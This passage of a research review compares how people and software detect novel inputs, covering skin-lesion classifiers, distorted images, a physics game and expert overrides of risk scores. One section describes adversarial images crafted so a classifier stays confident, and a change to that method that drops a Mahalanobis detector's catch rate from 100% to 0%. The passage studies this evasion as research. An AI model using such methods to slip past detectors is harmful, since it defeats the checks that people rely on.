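In a whole batch of 30 images, the best programs classified about 19 correctly and the dermatologists about 16. The dermatologists did better on conditions the programs had not been trained on, but still put only 26% of those images in the ninth category.

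Their AUROC for the ninth category was also higher, so their lead did not come simply from using that category more often. The programs could hardly separate conditions they had not been trained on from those they had. On the full test set, the 25 best programs put 11% of images of untrained conditions in the ninth category, along with 8% of squamous cell carcinomas and 7% of dermatofibromas. Choosing among the nine categories at random would also have been right 11% of the time.

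Several teams had seriously tried to solve the problem. The winning team trained on additional images of healthy skin, warts and cysts, and others measured how evenly a program spread its probability over the eight diseases. The winning program still recognised only 1.6% of the untrained images. The competition's scoring may have contributed, because it gave each of the nine categories equal weight, although *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* counts 2,047 untrained images among the 8,238 in the test set, or about a quarter. A program that never used the ninth category lost at most 11 percentage points and avoided wrongly rejecting any of the eight diseases.

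The 25 best programs labelled 47.1% of the images of conditions they had not been trained on as cancer. They labelled a third of these images as basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% as melanoma and 6.9% as squamous cell carcinoma. They also labelled 44% of scars as basal cell carcinoma and 31% of harmless variations in skin colour as melanoma. The main results include no matching figure for the dermatologists, and some errors in this test, such as mistaking a scar for a harmless mole, would not lead to a biopsy. The study therefore shows that dermatologists recognised more of these conditions as outside the list, but not how many needless biopsies they would have ordered.

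The test was reasonably fair, but the dermatologists had an advantage because they knew eczema, psoriasis and scars from their work, so the result does not show how they would do with a disease they had never seen. The programs also date from 2019 and are older than most of the detectors described earlier.

#### A broader list of diseases

One way to reduce this problem is to train the model on more diseases. In *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier*, Han, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues (2022) tested a program that covers 184 skin conditions. Of 340 photographs that patients had sent to an online dermatology service, 35 showed conditions outside the 184. The program's first diagnosis was correct for 46.5% of the photographs, compared with 60.1% for dermatologists in an earlier study of the same collection.

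Han and colleagues attribute the program's poor result on this collection to the conditions it hadn't trained on, but those conditions can't account for the whole gap between the program and the dermatologists. Even if the program had correctly diagnosed all 35 photographs of them, its accuracy would have risen by only 10.3 points, to 56.8%. The program must also have been less accurate than the dermatologists on conditions it had trained on.

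#### Newer models and rare tumours

A study published in June 2026 tested a more recent model on cases that deliberately included rare and atypical tumours. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports that 652 physicians and three AI systems diagnosed cases from a set of 1,117, using nine diagnostic categories. The strongest AI system was PanDerm, a dermatology foundation model, trained on broad data before engineers adapted it to this task.

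| Reader | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Physicians with more than ten years of experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, magnified images only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with ordinary photographs and patient details | 66.3% |
| Dermatologists with less than one year of experience | 59.1% |
| First-generation convolutional network | 56.7% |

Every group of physicians did better than the older network, as HealthDay's *Performance of AI, human readers compared for skin lesion diagnosis* also reports. The newer model did almost as well as the most experienced physicians and much better than beginners. In deciding only whether a lesion was benign or malignant, it had a balanced accuracy of 82%, against 65% for the physicians, mainly because it correctly identified 94% of the benign lesions. The most experienced physicians missed the fewest cancers.

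These figures measure diagnosis. A rare tumour can still belong to one of the nine categories, and a model can diagnose such tumours fairly well without being able to recognise a case that fits none of them. The results make it less likely that current models can't handle unusual cases in general, but they don't provide newer figures to replace the 26% and 6% from the 2019 competition.

### Poor and unfamiliar photographs

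PanDerm lost six points of accuracy when it received ordinary photographs and patient details along with the magnified images. The researchers think the likely cause was a covariate shift, because the added photographs were taken from farther away than the close-ups in the model's training data. Human readers, by contrast, benefit from such context, according to the researchers.

Han and colleagues compared a diagnostic program with six general physicians on 1,282 photographs that members of an online melanoma community had posted. They classed 787 of the photographs as adequate in quality and 495 as inadequate. The program's first diagnosis was correct more often than the physicians' on the adequate photographs (43.2% against 35.8%) but less often on the inadequate ones (32.9% against 38.4%). When each could offer three diagnoses, the program was ahead even on the inadequate photographs,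 with 60.8% against 53.3%.

The study has two weaknesses. First, the lesions were not biopsied for the study, so Han and colleagues used the majority opinion of five specialists as the correct answer. Specialists and general physicians may make the same mistake on a blurred photograph, which would make the physicians look more accurate than they were. Second, the poor photographs showed different lesions from the good ones. The physicians did slightly better on the poor photographs, so those lesions may have been easier cases. If so, the program's loss from poor quality was larger than ten points.

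The program was also less likely to flag a lesion as cancer when the photograph was poor. At the more sensitive of its two thresholds, it flagged 74% of the suspected cancers in good photographs and 53% in poor ones, while the share of benign lesions it correctly cleared rose from 73% to 83%. Its AUROC fell only slightly, from 81.0% to 78.4%, so it still ranked the lesions about as well, but its scores shifted relative to the fixed threshold. A clinic that had set this threshold using good photographs would miss nearly half of the suspected cancers in poor ones.

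A reviewer who notices that a photograph is blurred can ask for another, but Han and colleagues did not test whether the physicians would do so. They cite another team's automated check that rejects 50% of the poor photographs (its hit rate) and 20% of the good ones (its false-alarm rate). This is a modest result for a defect that people can often see at a glance.

Features of the skin itself can have a similar effect. In the 2019 competition, the 25 best programs correctly labelled 82% of moles without a crust but only 35% of moles with one, because moles rarely have crusts. Combalia and colleagues did not break down the dermatologists' answers this way, so it is unknown whether crusts also lowered their accuracy.

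### Distorted images

To compare people and models on blur, noise and other distortions, researchers need to know how severe each distortion is. A setting of 10 on a blurring filter has no obvious equivalent in contrast or noise. Xu and colleagues measure severity by its effect on people:

Δ = (*l̄*_distorted − *l̄*_undistorted) / *s*_undistorted

Here *l̄* is the average of people's accuracies expressed as log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], and *s* is the standard deviation of those log-odds for undistorted images. Suppose people name 95% of undistorted images correctly and 70% of blurred ones. The log-odds are 2.94 and 0.85, so if *s* is 0.5, Δ is about −4.2. A noise setting that also gives −4.2 is as difficult for people as this amount of blur.

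Xu and colleagues applied the scale to an existing collection in which four people had seen each of 65 distortion conditions. The scores fell into four groups, from conditions that hardly affected people to those in which they were guessing. Models were usually more accurate than people on the easiest group. People often did better than the models on strongly blurred images, but strong changes in contrast did not alter the ranking in the same way.

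People and models also made different types of errors. People tended to fail on the same images as one another, and no model's errors resembled a person's as closely as another person's did. Models that link images and text came closest, under both mild and strong distortions.

Borji's experiment directly compared how well the five participants and a convolutional network classified CIFAR-10 photographs with increasing amounts of random noise. The size of the noise is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels, and a size of 16 is about as large as the image content itself. Random answers would be right 10% of the time, but the participants could also choose "cannot tell", which counted as wrong.

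| Size of random change | People correct | Network correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 93% |
| 2.5 | 81% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 20% |
| 8 | 44% | 15% |
| 16 | 5% | 15% |

The network did better than the participants on clean photographs but much worse once the noise became noticeable. With only five participants, the individual percentages are uncertain, but a gap of about 30 points at three successive levels is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The network was not specially trained on noisy images, and such training would probably have narrowed the gap.

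Both studies measured how well people can still do the model's task on distorted images, which matters only after someone has realised that the model's answer is unreliable. Neither asked people to flag the distorted images. The evidence on detectors comes from tests by Kozyra and Reinert, in which detectors did only slightly better than guessing on damaged CIFAR-10 photographs. People would presumably notice heavy noise or blur far more reliably, but they might do no better than the detectors on milder damage, which they could fail to see.

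### Images that only the model can still label

Borji's main experiment used images that a person could no longer recognise but that a classifier still labelled as before. An algorithm started with a photograph the classifier had labelled correctly and altered it in small steps, keeping the confidence in the correct label high and the total change above a chosen size. The photographs gradually turned into coloured noise, while the classifier's confidence stayed at about 100%.

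The same five participants tried to name these images. The table compares how often they chose "cannot tell" with how often three detectors flagged the images, at thresholds that gave a 5% false-alarm rate on clean photographs.

| Size of crafted change | People correct | People who could not tell | Softmax and energy | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 6% | 0% | 100% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
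| 5 | 63% | 11% | 0% | 100% |
| 8 | 37% | 37% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 8% | 83% | 0% | 100% |

A "cannot tell" answer is close to what a reviewer would report, though not quite the same as "unusual". People gave this answer for 83% of the most altered images and 7% of clean photographs, a false-alarm rate similar to the detectors'. However, only 12 answers concern the largest change, and the 95% confidence interval for people's accuracy there runs from 0% to 25%.

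Softmax and energy detectors failed because the algorithm kept the classifier's output confident, and those detectors examine only that output. Mahalanobis distance did much better than people on slightly altered images. At a size of 1, however, people could still name the photograph as well as before and the model's answer was correct, so a flag would be useful only to someone who wanted to know about tampering.

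The success of Mahalanobis distance was also fragile. On a vision transformer, it caught only 43% to 50% of such images, and a nearest-neighbour detector flagged none. Borji then changed the algorithm to also keep the image's features close to those of familiar images. Detection by Mahalanobis distance fell from 100% to 0%, while the classifier still gave the original label at least 99% of the time. The change to the image was as large as before, with a size of about 12. At this size, participants had named only 9% of the original crafted images and said they could not tell for 78%. Borji did not show them the new versions, but they would probably have found them just as strange.

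Such images are unlikely to reach a clinic by accident. They matter where someone might try to deceive a model, because an attacker who can calculate how to evade a detector has no similar way to calculate how to fool a person. The experiment does not show that a person would resist attacks designed to deceive people.

### Objects of the wrong size

People do worse than software when a familiar object has an unlikely size. In *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes*, Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues (2017) asked people to search for particular objects in pictures of scenes. People often missed objects that were far too large for their surroundings, even though these were easier to see than objects of normal size. They missed giant objects more often than normal ones even when they looked straight at them. Deep neural networks did not have this difficulty.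 UC Santa Barbara's *In Plain Sight* gives the example of an enormous blue toothbrush that viewers at first overlook.

People were actively searching for the object they missed, so this differs from inattentional blindness. Eckstein and colleagues explain the result as a side effect of a useful strategy. People quickly work out how large a toothbrush should be in a given scene and ignore things of other sizes, which saves them from examining every long, thin object. A network that relies less on the scene will find the giant toothbrush, but it may also be more likely to mistake a toothbrush-shaped object that is much too big or too small for a toothbrush.

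The experiment tested whether people and networks could find the object, not whether they could tell that its size was wrong. A network that identifies a toothbrush equally well at any size has not detected anything unusual about it, whereas a person who finally sees the giant toothbrush will know at once that it is strange. The networks' advantage is therefore in locating such objects. To flag them as unusual, a system would need a further step, such as comparing each object's size with the rest of the scene.

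The networks also date from 2017. Models that make more use of context might have acquired some of the human habit along with its benefits, so the result may not hold for current systems.

### Changed rules in a game

A novel input can also be a situation where familiar actions have new effects. In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) tested this with a version of Angry Birds, a video game where players launch birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. Each trial began with ordinary levels and at some point switched permanently to levels with one of eight changes. The 47 human players, none of them experts, played one to four ordinary levels and then four changed ones in each trial. After every level, they reported whether they had noticed anything novel.

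A trial counted as a success if the player reported a novelty after the change and never before it. Players succeeded in 96% of trials and needed an average of 1.07 changed levels to notice. Four programs also had to detect the change without help. The best, Datalab, succeeded in about 45% of trials and, when it succeeded, needed roughly eight levels to detect the change.

| Change to the game | Players | Datalab |
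|---|---|---|
| A pig or block has a new colour | 100% | 65% |
| The slingshot is on the other side | 100% | 27% |
| A storm follows the first bird's death | 97% | 46% |
| Gravity is inverted | 96% | 44% |
| A fan blows objects sideways | 95% | 49% |
| Round wooden objects become magnetic | 95% | 42% |
| An air current pushes down instead of up | 92% | 43% |
| An air current pushes up harder | 90% | 44% |

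The players did slightly worse on changes they couldn't see before shooting. The hardest case was a stronger air current in levels that needed only one direct shot, where a small adjustment of the aim was enough. Their success in those levels did not depend on whether they had reported the change. People can evidently correct for something new without realising it, and a supervisor who relied on their reports would then not learn of the change.

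Pinto, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains*, studied hidden changes of this kind in the same game. A pig might look normal but be unusually bouncy, so a player can detect the change only by making the pig move in a way that reveals it. If no shot can reach the pig, neither a person nor a program can detect the change. Pinto and colleagues calculated each level's difficulty from the positions of the objects and the available shots, and found that it agreed with how difficult human players found the detection. A comparison between people and software could use such a measure to tell whether a change was missed because the observer was poor or because the level made detection impossible.

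#### How fair the comparison was

The players had several advantages in *NovPhy*. They could tell from the question after every level that changes were likely, whereas a reviewer in a hospital has no such prompt. They also had fewer chances to raise a false alarm than the programs, which played between one and 40 ordinary levels per trial. If all trial lengths were equally common, an observer who wrongly reported a novelty after 5% of ordinary levels would avoid false alarms in 88% of the players' trials but only 41% of the programs' trials.

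The programs also had much less information than the players, who watched the screen. The programs detected novelty only from changes in how often they passed a level, so they could not detect that a pig had turned pink. Gamage and colleagues acknowledge that detection was easy in their setup because every change was designed to defeat the old solution. They were more interested in how well players and programs adapted. Seven more advanced learning programs were told when the change occurred, so the study did not measure their ability to detect it.

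The 96% is good evidence that people notice abrupt changes in a simple physical world when asked to watch for them. The gap between 96% and 45% is weak evidence about software in general, because three of the four programs were entries from an Angry Birds competition and the fourth shot at random. None was a general-purpose model that could examine a screenshot and describe what had changed, so the gap cannot be applied to the models of 2026.

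### Results by kind of novelty

Novel inputs were common in all three studies that asked people to detect them. They made up half of Fort and colleagues' photographs, about a sixth of the dermatologists' images and at least half of the game players' levels. People miss more targets when targets are rare, while a detector with a fixed threshold has the same hit rate regardless of how rare they are. The people in these studies would therefore probably miss more novel inputs in routine work, where such inputs are rarer.

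| Kind of novelty | Who did better | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New category of everyday object | About equal for a list of ten familiar categories; software probably better for long lists | Weak. Fort and colleagues tested themselves, and the AUROCs are not directly comparable |
| Disease missing from the model's training | Dermatologists, 26% against 6% | Moderate. Both had the same task, but the programs date from 2019 |
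| Rare and atypical tumours | Highly experienced physicians, narrowly; the newer model beat beginners | Good for diagnosis. No test of detection |
| Poor photographs | Physicians' accuracy held steady while the program's fell | Weak to moderate. Six physicians, no biopsies and no test of detection |
| Strong blur or noise | People, in most comparisons | Moderate for recognition. No test of detection |
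| Crafted images, detector not targeted | Mahalanobis distance on a convolutional network; people did better than softmax and energy | Weak. Five participants |
| Crafted images, detector targeted | Probably people | Very weak. Nobody showed people these versions |
| Familiar object of the wrong size | Networks | Moderate for finding the object. No test of noticing that its size is wrong |
| Changed rules in a game | People, 96% against 45% | Good for people who expect changes. Weak for software, and no evidence on 2026 models |

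## When people overrule a model because a case looks exceptional

A person who notices that a case is unusual still has to decide whether to override the model. Overriding helps only if they can tell real exceptions from imagined ones. The standard example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared expert judgement with statistical formulas. As Recht (2025) recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, a table of past behaviour shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should lower the estimate to nearly zero. A case with a rare, decisive fact that a formula leaves out is therefore called a broken-leg case.

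### When an exception justifies an override

Overriding the table is right here because the table doesn't already reflect the broken leg, anyone can check that the leg is broken, and the injury is serious enough to reverse the prediction. Most unusual facts are weaker evidence. The odds that Glotz will go are 9 to 1, so a fact should reverse the prediction only if it is more than nine times as common on the Fridays he stays at home as on the Fridays he goes. Suppose he has a headache on 30% of the Fridays he stays at home and on 10% of the Fridays he goes. A headache makes him more likely to stay at home, but he still goes on 75% of the Fridays when he has one, so a friend who overrides the table because of a headache will usually be wrong.

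Recht explains why a person can rarely beat a good formula without information the formula lacks. If the future resembles the past, no rule using the same data can have better average accuracy than predicting whichever outcome was more common among past cases with the same recorded data. A person can still do better with information from outside the data, or on a case for which the past is a poor guide, as it may be for a novel input. Meehl accepted that experts might have a special ability to notice the unusual, but insisted that once an expert has made a prediction, "we can check up on him actuarially", by counting how often such predictions come true.

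### Too many broken legs

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) pooled 136 studies in which experts and formulas made diagnoses or predicted behaviour. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies and the experts in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. In most of the studies, the experts had all of the formula's data and some additional information, so they had a chance to notice exceptional facts that the formula left out. The eight studies that favoured the experts had no obvious features in common.

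These totals cover all cases together, so an expert could be good at exceptions and still do worse than the formula overall. A more direct test is to show people the formula's answer and let them change it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, report that people did worse than the formula alone in the few settings where anyone had tried this. They object to overrides because people find too many exceptions, which Meehl called "broken legs".

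One of these experiments asked people which baseball players had won an annual award. The researchers told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Always following this rule would have given them 14 correct answers. Participants averaged fewer, and those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who didn't, apparently because they used the rule less often.

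Dawes also tested exceptions in graduate admissions at Oregon. He told his colleagues on the committee that a formula based on grades and test scores would screen out weak applicants, but he secretly sent them any applicant below the cut-off who seemed to have a strength the formula missed. None of his colleagues noticed, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. The strengths may have been real, but they were not decisive because for each of these applicants, another above the cut-off had a comparable strength. The test shows only that the committee agreed with the formula, since nobody could observe how the rejected applicants would have done as students.

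### The cost of imagined exceptions

Suppose a model is right on 90% of ordinary cases and 20% of exceptions, and 2% of cases are exceptions. Out of 10,000 cases, it gets 8,820 of the 9,800 ordinary ones and 40 of the 200 exceptions right, for an accuracy of 88.6%. If a reviewer overrides the model on every case they think is exceptional, the new accuracy depends on the reviewer's hit rate, their false-alarm rate, and how often their own answer is right.

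In a task with many possible answers, such as diagnosis, a model might be right on 20% of exceptions and 90% of ordinary cases, and a reviewer might be right on 70% of the cases they take over, whether or not these are real exceptions. Each exception the reviewer catches would then add 0.5 correct answers on average (70% minus 20%), and each false alarm would lose 0.2 (90% minus 70%).

Mistaking an ordinary case for an exception does more harm in a yes-or-no task, because overriding the model means reversing its answer. If the reviewer's choice of cases is otherwise unrelated to whether the model is right, they will be right on 80% of the exceptions they override but only 10% of the ordinary cases. On average, overriding an exception adds 0.6 correct answers, and overriding an ordinary case loses 0.8.

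| Reviewer's hit rate | Reviewer's false-alarm rate | Overall accuracy, many possible answers | Overall accuracy, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | No overrides | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| 50% | 1% | 88.9% | 88.4% |
| 80% | 1% | 89.2% | 88.8% |
| 80% | 5% | 88.4% | 85.6% |
| 80% | 10% | 87.4% | 81.7% |
| 100% | 0% | 89.6% | 89.8% |

A reviewer who catches only a fifth of the exceptions still improves the results if they almost never override the model on ordinary cases. Catching four-fifths of the exceptions but also overriding 5% of ordinary cases makes the results worse. Exceptions are so rare that even a perfect reviewer adds little more than one percentage point.

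The break-even point is easier to see from the share *q* of overridden cases that are real exceptions. Overriding raises accuracy when

*q* × (gain per catch) > (1 − *q*) × (loss per false alarm)

For overrides to help, *q* has to exceed 0.2/0.7, or about 29%, when there are many possible answers, and 0.8/1.4, or about 57%, in the yes-or-no task. A reviewer with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, which would be excellent for a detector, would override 190 exceptions and 490 ordinary cases. *q* would then be 190/680, or about 28%, which is just below even the 29% threshold.

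Overriding the model is much more likely to improve accuracy when exceptions are common. If they make up 20% of cases, like the uncommon skin conditions in the earlier example, the model's accuracy is only 76%. A reviewer who catches 80% of the exceptions, wrongly flags 5% of ordinary cases and gets 70% of the cases they take over right would raise overall accuracy to 83.2%.

Every error counts equally in all these figures. When exceptions are 2% of cases, the same reviewer gains 80 correct answers on exceptions and loses 98 on ordinary cases. If an error on an exception does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as an error on an ordinary case, the overrides are worthwhile even though they lower accuracy. A clinic where the exceptions are dangerous could reasonably accept lower accuracy, but it would need to know roughly how many false alarms to expect.

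### Overrides of recidivism scores

Much of the field evidence comes from criminal justice, where staff often use a questionnaire to score a person's risk of reoffending and can then assign a different risk level. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* covers more than 40,000 people assessed with the Ontario version of one such questionnaire. Staff overrode the score in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of these changes raised the risk level. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less accurately than the originals. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012), in *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, also found that overrides reduced predictive accuracy, especially for people who had committed sexual offences.

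The pattern is similar for young people. Parent and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*, studied 597 young people in Québec. Staff overrode the youth version of the questionnaire in 32.5% of cases, again mostly upwards, and the overrides did not improve its predictions. Parent and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Guay and Parent in which overrides made the predictions worse.

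Staff who override this often cannot be responding only to rare facts. If 2% of the Ontario cases were real exceptions, at least 87% of the overrides concerned ordinary cases. The preference for higher risk levels also suggests a motive other than accuracy. An officer may face blame if a person they rated low-risk commits a violent crime, but nobody finds out when a high rating was unnecessary. Some of these overrides may be defensible as caution even though they are poor predictions.

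A risk level is also hard to judge fairly after staff have acted on it. An override that raises the level can bring closer supervision, and if that supervision prevents a crime, the override looks like a mistake. Dawes and colleagues discuss a similar defence of psychiatric ward staff, who took precautions with the patients they expected to become violent, but object that people invent a new explanation like this for each unwelcome result, without data to support it.

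Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied people on parole in Georgia, where an algorithm scores each person from 1 to 10 and recommends one of three levels of supervision. They analysed 8,352 people whose scores were close to a boundary between levels, and used the random assignment of parole officers to estimate the causal effect of overriding the algorithm. Reoffending fell when officers chose closer supervision than the algorithm recommended, but did not change significantly when they chose lighter supervision.

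In the raw figures, 55% of the people whom officers moved to a higher supervision level were arrested again within three years, compared with 62% of those for whom officers followed the algorithm. The closer supervision seems to have worked, but in a test of predictive accuracy, the lower arrest rate would count as evidence that officers had moved the wrong people up. This weakens the case against upward overrides in the other studies, which measured only prediction.

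This does not show that the officers recognised exceptions. Assamidanov and Powell suggest that officers sometimes identify factors the algorithm doesn't use, but closer supervision might have reduced arrests for almost anyone near the boundary. People whom officers moved up also had more previous arrests for violence than those for whom officers followed the algorithm (1.32 on average against 0.92) and had spent longer in prison (2.49 years against 1.66). The algorithm already used both facts, so officers may partly have counted them twice.

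### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

A software fault provided a better test of whether people can tell when a model is wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a program showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation if one of the component scores, for the risk that a child would have to leave home, was 18 or more.

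The fault made the program misread some records, often as zeros, so some scores were too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and what the workers had done. The data cover 11,802 reports, after excluding those that the law required workers to investigate.

Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. The investigations mostly supported these choices. Of the investigated cases in this range, social workers accepted for services more than half of those with too low a score, compared with 15% of the others. When the correct score would have meant that workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation, they investigated at about the same rate however low the displayed score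 was.

They were less successful with scores that were too high. They were clearly less likely to investigate a report with an inflated score only when the score was in the highest range. They investigated 66% of the reports that the program marked as needing approval to dismiss, and still 57% of those it had marked by mistake.

After the program arrived, the investigation rate for reports with a correct placement score of 18 or more rose from 58% to 71%, so the workers had not simply ignored it. But they may not have realised that any particular score was wrong, because a worker who weighed the score against the call and the family's records would produce the same pattern. The study therefore shows that people with their own information can limit the damage from a faulty model, but it does not show that they can recognise the fault.

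The situation resembled a broken-leg case because the worker had access to the correct history, which was missing from the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could consult the original records and had learned to do the job without a score. They don't know whether staff who joined later would do as well. Many of the scoring errors were also small, and the study mostly judged correctness against the repaired score, which is only a prediction.

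Newer studies also show workers using the scores selectively. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded middling scores but paid attention to extreme ones. If this is typical, a falsely extreme score is more likely to mislead caseworkers than a falsely middling one. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on a child-protection algorithm, presents suggestive evidence from workers' discussion notes that they redirected investigations to children at greater risk of harm, whatever risk the algorithm had predicted. Its comparisons of alternative policies also favour workers with the algorithm over full automation.

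### Information the model lacks

Experts who beat a formula outright also tend to have more information than it uses. Dawes and colleagues describe a study in which a critical-care doctor predicted the outcome of severe illness better than APACHE-II, a scoring system based on physiological measurements and chronic health. The doctor had examined the patients, taken their histories and reviewed their X-rays. In a business study by Blattberg and Hoch (1990), experts also had more information than the forecasting models. Blattberg and Hoch recommended giving the model and the manager equal weight.

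Averaging the two forecasts is safer than overriding the model because a mistaken exception moves the result only halfway to the person's forecast. If a model forecasts sales of 1,000 units and a manager wrongly expects a rare event to cut them to 400, the average is 700. The error is still large, but it is half the manager's. Averaging works less well for a choice between two actions. As Grove and Meehl point out, a committee cannot both admit and reject the same applicant.

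Dawes and colleagues would instead add the missing information to the model. A later version of the medical system, APACHE-III, predicted survival in intensive care better than doctors did. Adding information suits facts that recur often enough for someone to estimate their effect, but a broken leg may be too rare for that.

Dawes and colleagues also propose entering an expert's overall impression into the model as a variable. For exceptions, this could be a yes-or-no entry recording whether the reviewer thinks the case is unusual. Even if the exceptions were all different, the organisation could learn how much weight such warnings deserve. If only 10% of the warnings were justified, a warning should change the model's answer only when its prediction was already doubtful.

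### Judging an override

The field evidence suggests that overrides help when they draw on a relevant fact that the model doesn't have, and are more likely to do harm when they give extra weight to something it already takes into account. A reviewer therefore needs to know what information the model uses. For example, a dermatologist who recognises eczema, for which the classifier has no category, has a relevant fact that the classifier lacks. If the dermatologist merely feels that an ordinary mole looks odd, the feeling may justify another look or a second opinion, but it rarely justifies replacing the model's answer, especially if the dermatologist has had little feedback on similar feelings.

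An organisation can check whether its overrides improve accuracy without agreeing on which cases were exceptions. It can record the model's answer and the reviewer's in each overridden case, later find out the correct answer, and count the cases in which exactly one of them was right. Overrides improve accuracy if the reviewer was right in more of these cases than the model was. With 60 such cases, the reviewer would have to be right in at least 39 for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A reviewer who overrides the model twice a week would need about seven months to produce 60 cases, and longer if both answers were sometimes wrong.

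Checking whether an override was right works best when the decision does not affect the outcome being checked. A biopsy can show whether a lesion was cancerous whichever answer the clinic followed, provided the clinic also follows up the patients it sends home. In parole cases, however, closer supervision can prevent the offence that would have shown whether the officer was right.

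## Detectors and people working together

In several of these comparisons, people and software failed on different inputs. Dermatologists recognised more of the skin conditions missing from the programs' training data than the programs did, while Mahalanobis distance detected slightly altered photographs that people named as easily as unaltered ones. An organisation that uses both could therefore catch more novel inputs than with either alone. The gain depends on how often one catches what the other misses.

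### The arithmetic of two observers

Suppose a detector catches 70% of novel inputs, a reviewer working separately on the same cases catches 60%, and the organisation acts whenever either flags a case. A novel input then goes unnoticed only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of novel inputs, so together they catch 88%.

If the misses are correlated, the chance that both miss is

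*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation.

| Correlation between misses | Novel inputs that at least one catches |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 0.25 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 77% |
| 0.8 | 70% |

In the last row, the reviewer catches nothing that the detector misses. People and detectors are likely to miss the same inputs when a change is subtle for any observer, or when they share a bias, as they do towards marks that resemble their target.

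False alarms also add up. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of ordinary cases and the reviewer 3%, together they flag about 8%. The organisation could instead lower the detector's threshold until the detector alone wrongly flags 8%. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, the detector would then catch about 77% of novel inputs, the same as the pair with a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding the reviewer is better than lowering the threshold only if the two also tend to raise false alarms on the same cases, which would keep the combined rate below 8%.

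All of this applies only if the reviewer examines every case. If the reviewer sees only the cases the detector flags, the pair catches a novel input only when both recognize it. If their misses are independent, they would catch 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of novel inputs, fewer than either would alone, although false alarms would fall to 0.15%. Many systems work this way because reviewing every case is expensive.

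### A detector that warns the person

A detector can mark unusual cases and leave the decision to a person. *Warnings and Endorsements* describes three online experiments on this arrangement, in which participants adjusted an AI's predictions. The AI was less reliable on cases unlike its training data, so participants should have adjusted those predictions more.

Participants adjusted the model's predictions for usual and unusual cases by amounts that were too similar. Suppose a model overestimates the price of ordinary houses by $5,000 and of unusually large ones by $50,000. Someone who knows only that the model tends to overestimate might subtract $20,000 every time. The ordinary predictions would then be $15,000 too low, which is worse than before, and the unusual ones would still be $30,000 too high. In the experiment, participants who saw a mixture of usual and unusual cases were 143%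 to 176% farther from the best possible prediction than participants who saw only one kind.

Warnings on unusual cases reduced participants' distance from the best prediction by 35% on average, notices that a case was usual ("endorsements") reduced it by 28%, and the two together by 49%. The benefit also held for cases only slightly outside the range of the training data. If the figures from the separate experiments can be combined, participants with both kinds of notice would still be 24% to 41% farther from the best prediction than those who saw only one kind of case.

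The main limitation is that the warnings were correct. They appeared when a case's recorded values were outside those in the training data, which a program can check exactly. A detector for images has no such exact check and makes mistakes. Where novel inputs are rare, most of its warnings will be false, and a person who makes a large adjustment after each one will make many good predictions worse. Endorsements would nearly always be right but would add little information. With one novel input in 1,000 and a detector that has a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, an endorsement lowers the chance that a case is novel from 0.1% to about 0.005%.

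#### Signals that are sometimes wrong

In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had 135 people classify noisy photographs, first alone and then with advice from one of three versions of a network. About half the participants saw only the network's top answer. The others also saw its confidence in each category, shown as shades of green.

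With the most accurate network, displaying confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14%. With the least accurate network, it lowered the odds by 23%, and participants changed their own answers more often. Unlike the other two, this network had not been trained on noisy images, so the photographs were out-of-distribution for it. Its confidence was also the worst calibrated, meaning it matched the network's true accuracy least closely. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues can't tell whether the poor calibration or the poor accuracy caused the harm. Either way, displaying confidence made correct answers less likely when the images were novel to the model.

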